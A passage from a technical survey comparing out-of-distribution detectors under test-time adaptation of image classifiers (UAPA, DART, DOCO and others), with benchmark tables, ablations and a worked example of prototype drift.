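S_proto is 1 minus the input's highest cosine similarity to any class weight. UAPA computes it with a frozen copy of the original network, so updates can't make these prototypes outdated. S_unc comes from the adapting network and is high when the input's logits are low compared with those of other inputs in the batch. UAPA treats an input as unknown if S reaches a fixed threshold.

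A second set of prototypes follows the adapting network:

1. Store the features of inputs sorted as known, grouped by predicted class.
2. After ten batches that contain such inputs, average each group and scale the result to length 1, giving b_c.
3. Update the prototype: μ_c ← 0.9 μ_c + 0.1 b_c, then scale it to length 1.
4. Clear the stored features.

Like UniEnt, the training objective lowers entropy for inputs identified as known and raises it for the rest. It also pulls the features of inputs identified as known towards their class prototype and pushes the features of the others away from the nearest prototype.

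The next table again gives accuracy, then AUROC. In the first three tests, half the images in each batch were unknown. The Tiny-ImageNet-C test uses a ResNet-50. In the last column, a fifth of the CIFAR classes served as unknowns, so known and unknown images were much more alike.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Tiny-ImageNet-C | Similar classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.7%, 77.9% | 53.3%, 60.6% | 22.4%, 48.1% | 66.8%, 46.8% |
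| TENT | 79.1%, 67.8% | 50.2%, 59.4% | 25.5%, 52.2% | 73.7%, 61.2% |
| UniEnt | 84.3%, 92.2% | 59.0%, 88.1% | 34.5%, 61.8% | 73.7%, 62.2% |
| ROSETTA | 84.9%, 85.1% | 59.5%, 87.0% | 34.1%, 65.6% | 71.8%, 61.4% |
| UAPA | 84.5%, 96.2% | 60.1%, 93.3% | 33.9%, 67.5% | 74.5%, 64.3% |

UAPA's lead over ROSETTA on CIFAR-10-C depends on which ROSETTA result is used. Hu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 85.1% for ROSETTA, which puts UAPA 11 points ahead. Zhao and colleagues reported 93.8% in the ROSETTA paper, which would cut the lead to 2 points. The lower figure is close to the 85.6% that Zhao and colleagues got without L_norm. They also reached 97.5% by adding ROSETTA to EATA, an adaptation method that selects reliable inputs. Hu and colleagues used one random seed throughout, so small differences may not be reliable.

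Updating the second set of prototypes helped detection much more than accuracy. Without these updates, AUROC fell from 96.2% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10-C and from 93.3% to 86.8% on CIFAR-100-C, while accuracy changed by half a point or less. Removing the whole prototype loss on CIFAR-100-C lowered AUROC less, to 89.6%. Training features towards poor prototypes can therefore be worse than leaving prototypes out of the loss.

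### DART moves the detector and leaves the model alone

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, keep the network's weights fixed. Their detector, DART, stores one prototype for all known inputs and one for all unknown inputs at each of several layers:

1. Divide the first batch into two groups by softmax confidence, and average each group's features at each layer to get the starting prototypes.
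2. Score each later input at each layer by d_U / (d_K + d_U), where d_K and d_U are its distances from the known and unknown prototypes. An input 3 units from the known prototype and 6 from the unknown one scores 0.67.
3. Use Otsu's method, which chooses the threshold that best divides the scores into two compact groups, to label each input as known or unknown.
4. Leave out features unusually far from their prototype, average the rest, and move each prototype a fifth of the way to its new average.
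5. Average the scores over the layers to get the final score.

Every tenth batch, DART also checks whether the prototypes have swapped roles. It exchanges them if the unknown prototype is much closer than the known one to the average of the inputs with high softmax confidence.

Lee and colleagues compared DART with detectors fitted to clean training images. The table shows AUROC with ImageNet as the known data, averaged over five unknown datasets. In the last column, the known and unknown images have the same corruption.

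| Detector | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 80.6% | 26.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 91.0% | 50.7% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 90.5% | 62.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 75.9% | 37.8% |
| ViM | 87.6% | 30.3% |
| Energy | 85.5% | 76.2% |
| DART | 96.1% | 89.1% |

Old statistics can therefore fail without any weight update, because corruption moves the features of known inputs. The plain Mahalanobis distance did far worse than chance. Mahalanobis++ did much better, so changes in feature length may explain part of the failure. But DART also had an advantage, since half the inputs in every batch were unknown and it could learn where their features lay. The comparison doesn't include a Mahalanobis detector refitted on corrupted known images.

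With CIFAR-100-C as the known data, DART's average AUROC was 77.7%, compared with 83.6% for OODD. OODD keeps a large store of known features and updates a store of unknown ones. DART needs far less memory, storing 9,680 numbers for an ImageNet ResNet-50, compared with 1.3 billion for OODD.

The ablations suggest that the starting labels matter most. With a ResNet-50 on corrupted ImageNet images, AUROC was 88.0% when the first batch was labelled using softmax confidence, 84.4% using energy and 93.8% using ODIN. Leaving out distant features added about 2 points. On CIFAR-100-C, switching swapped prototypes back raised average AUROC from 74.3% to 77.7%. Combining layers mainly made results more consistent, because different corruptions damage different layers.

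### How a prototype learns from its own mistakes

A moving prototype depends on the detector's own decisions. If the detector accepts unknown inputs as known, the prototype moves towards them, and the detector then accepts more of them.

Suppose known features are spread around 0 and unknown ones around 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the stream contains equal numbers of each. The detector accepts anything within 2 of its prototype, which starts at 0. It accepts 95% of known inputs and 16% of unknown ones, so the average accepted feature is 0.21. If each batch moves the prototype a tenth of the way to that average, the example develops as follows:

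| Stage | Prototype | Known inputs accepted | Unknown inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 95% | 16% |
| After 20 batches | 0.30 | 94% | 24% |
| After several hundred batches | about 1 | 84% | about 50% |

By batch 20 the prototype has already passed 0.21, because each shift makes the detector accept more unknown features, which raises the average of the accepted features. A slower moving average would delay the drift, but the prototype would still end at the same position. Near-OOD inputs are the main danger, because if the unknown features were centred at 5 instead, the detector would accept almost none of them and the prototype would stay within 0.01 of its correct position.

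Hu and colleagues prove that a UAPA update never moves a prototype's direction farther from the average of the stored features, but they acknowledge that this average may not match the true class centre. In the example, the prototype also moves towards the average of the accepted features at every step, yet it ends up in the wrong place.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that a wrong assignment can distort a stored prototype and so affect many later predictions. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) says that a moving average may keep outdated information when the input stream changes abruptly.

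Mistakes don't always build up, however. *Efficient Test-time Adaptation through Candidate Verification and Divergence Shifts* (2026) filled each class's memory with features from other classes, and the share of correct features rose steadily from zero as new inputs arrived. But those features all came from known classes. An unknown input belongs in no class's memory, so this result is little evidence of how well the method would recover from OOD contamination.

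### Streams with few, many or no unknown inputs

DART's results depend heavily on the mix of inputs. Lee and colleagues varied this mix, using ImageNet as the known data and iNaturalist as the unknown data.

| Known share of each batch | AUROC | AUROC with a balanced start and slower updates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84.7% | |
| 20% | 94.8% | |
| 50% | 96.5% | |
| 80% | 93.9% | |
| 90% | 70.3% | 96.2% |
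| 95% | | 95.3% |
| 99% | | 89.2% |

DART's default version fails when most inputs are known, as they would be in many deployed systems. The remedy starts with five batches that are half unknown, so a developer would need suitable unknown inputs in advance. Lee and colleagues don't report results for a stream with no unknown inputs. On such a stream, Otsu's method would still divide every batch in two, so DART would probably build its unknown prototype from unusual known inputs.

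*DynProto* (2026) builds prototypes of unknown inputs from stored test features. It performed worse when its store was first filled with crops of known training images than when the store started empty.

DART failed most severely when the known images had the strongest level of corruption and the unknown images had a weaker one. AUROC fell to 0.3%, which means DART ranked known and unknown images almost exactly backwards. Lee and colleagues suspect that the unknown images got higher softmax confidence, so the known and unknown prototypes were swapped from the start. The check for swapped prototypes uses the same confidence, so it would miss the error. They consider it unlikely that known and unknown images from one environment would differ this way in corruption. However, a smudge on part of a lens might cause such a difference if known and unknown objects tend to appear in different parts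 of the picture.

In tests on CIFAR-10-C, Hu and colleagues varied the share of unknown inputs from 10% to 90%. UAPA had the best combined score for accuracy and detection at every level. Its score was stable up to 70% and fell at 90%, where UAPA led the next-best method by only 0.6 points.

### Moving the features back to the old statistics

A developer can also adjust the features to fit the old statistics instead of refitting the statistics to new features. Yang and colleagues do this with DOCO, which keeps the network's weights fixed and learns eight prompts for a vision transformer. DOCO uses distance from the class weights to sort the inputs in each batch into known and unknown. It then adjusts the prompts so that the features of the known inputs match the overall mean and spread of stored features from 300 clean images, while preserving how similar the known inputs' features are to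 one another.

In the ImageNet test where half the inputs were unknown, DOCO had an accuracy of 61.5% and an AUROC of 82.7%, compared with 49.8% and 68.0% without adaptation. With 10% unknown inputs, DOCO's accuracy was 61.7% and its AUROC was 79.8%. With no unknown inputs, its accuracy was 60.6%.

Matching the old statistics doesn't guarantee correct labels. Bian, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Alignment*, give an example of four classes with features at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Reversing the sign of every feature leaves the overall mean, the spread, all pairwise similarities and every distance to the nearest prototype unchanged, so a prototype-based detector gives the same scores even though the classifier now misclassifies every image. They found a milder problem in DOCO itself, where the training loss fell at all 27 updates they checked, but the correct class's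 margin over a rival class also fell in 52% of their comparisons on known images.

### Updating the detector or the model

One test allows a rough comparison between the two approaches. The experiments on DART, ROSETTA and UAPA all used a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100 with AugMix, and tested it on an equal mix of corrupted CIFAR-100 images and corrupted images of house numbers. Without adaptation, the energy score had an AUROC of 60.5% in Lee and colleagues' experiment and 60.6% in the other two, so the set-ups appear to match closely.

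| What changes after deployment | Method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nearest neighbours | 66.4% |
| Nothing | Mahalanobis, several layers | 79.3% |
| The detector | DART | 79.8% |
| The detector | OODD | 87.4% |
| The model | TENT | 59.4% to 65.0% |
| The model | ROSETTA | 87.0% to 91.5% |
| The model | UAPA | 93.3% |

Updating the model gave both the best and the worst results. ROSETTA and UAPA also raised accuracy on known images by about 6 to 7 points, which DART and OODD can't do because they leave the classifier unchanged. But ROSETTA and UAPA trained on the house numbers they sorted as unknown, so their high AUROCs may partly reflect learning what corrupted house numbers look like. Testing them on a different kind of unknown input after the update would better show whether detection improved in general.

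As with class-incremental learning, none of these experiments runs a distance-based detector on the updated network with both old and refitted statistics to compare the two. UAPA uses a fixed copy of the original network in its sorting step so that the prototypes there don't become outdated, but this requires extra memory and computing time. *Distilling Image Prototypes for Guided Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) proposes generating new feature prototypes on demand in the adapting model's current feature space. A detector could use the same approach to refit its class means without keeping the original training set, but a Mahalanobis detector would still need an up-to-date covariance matrix.
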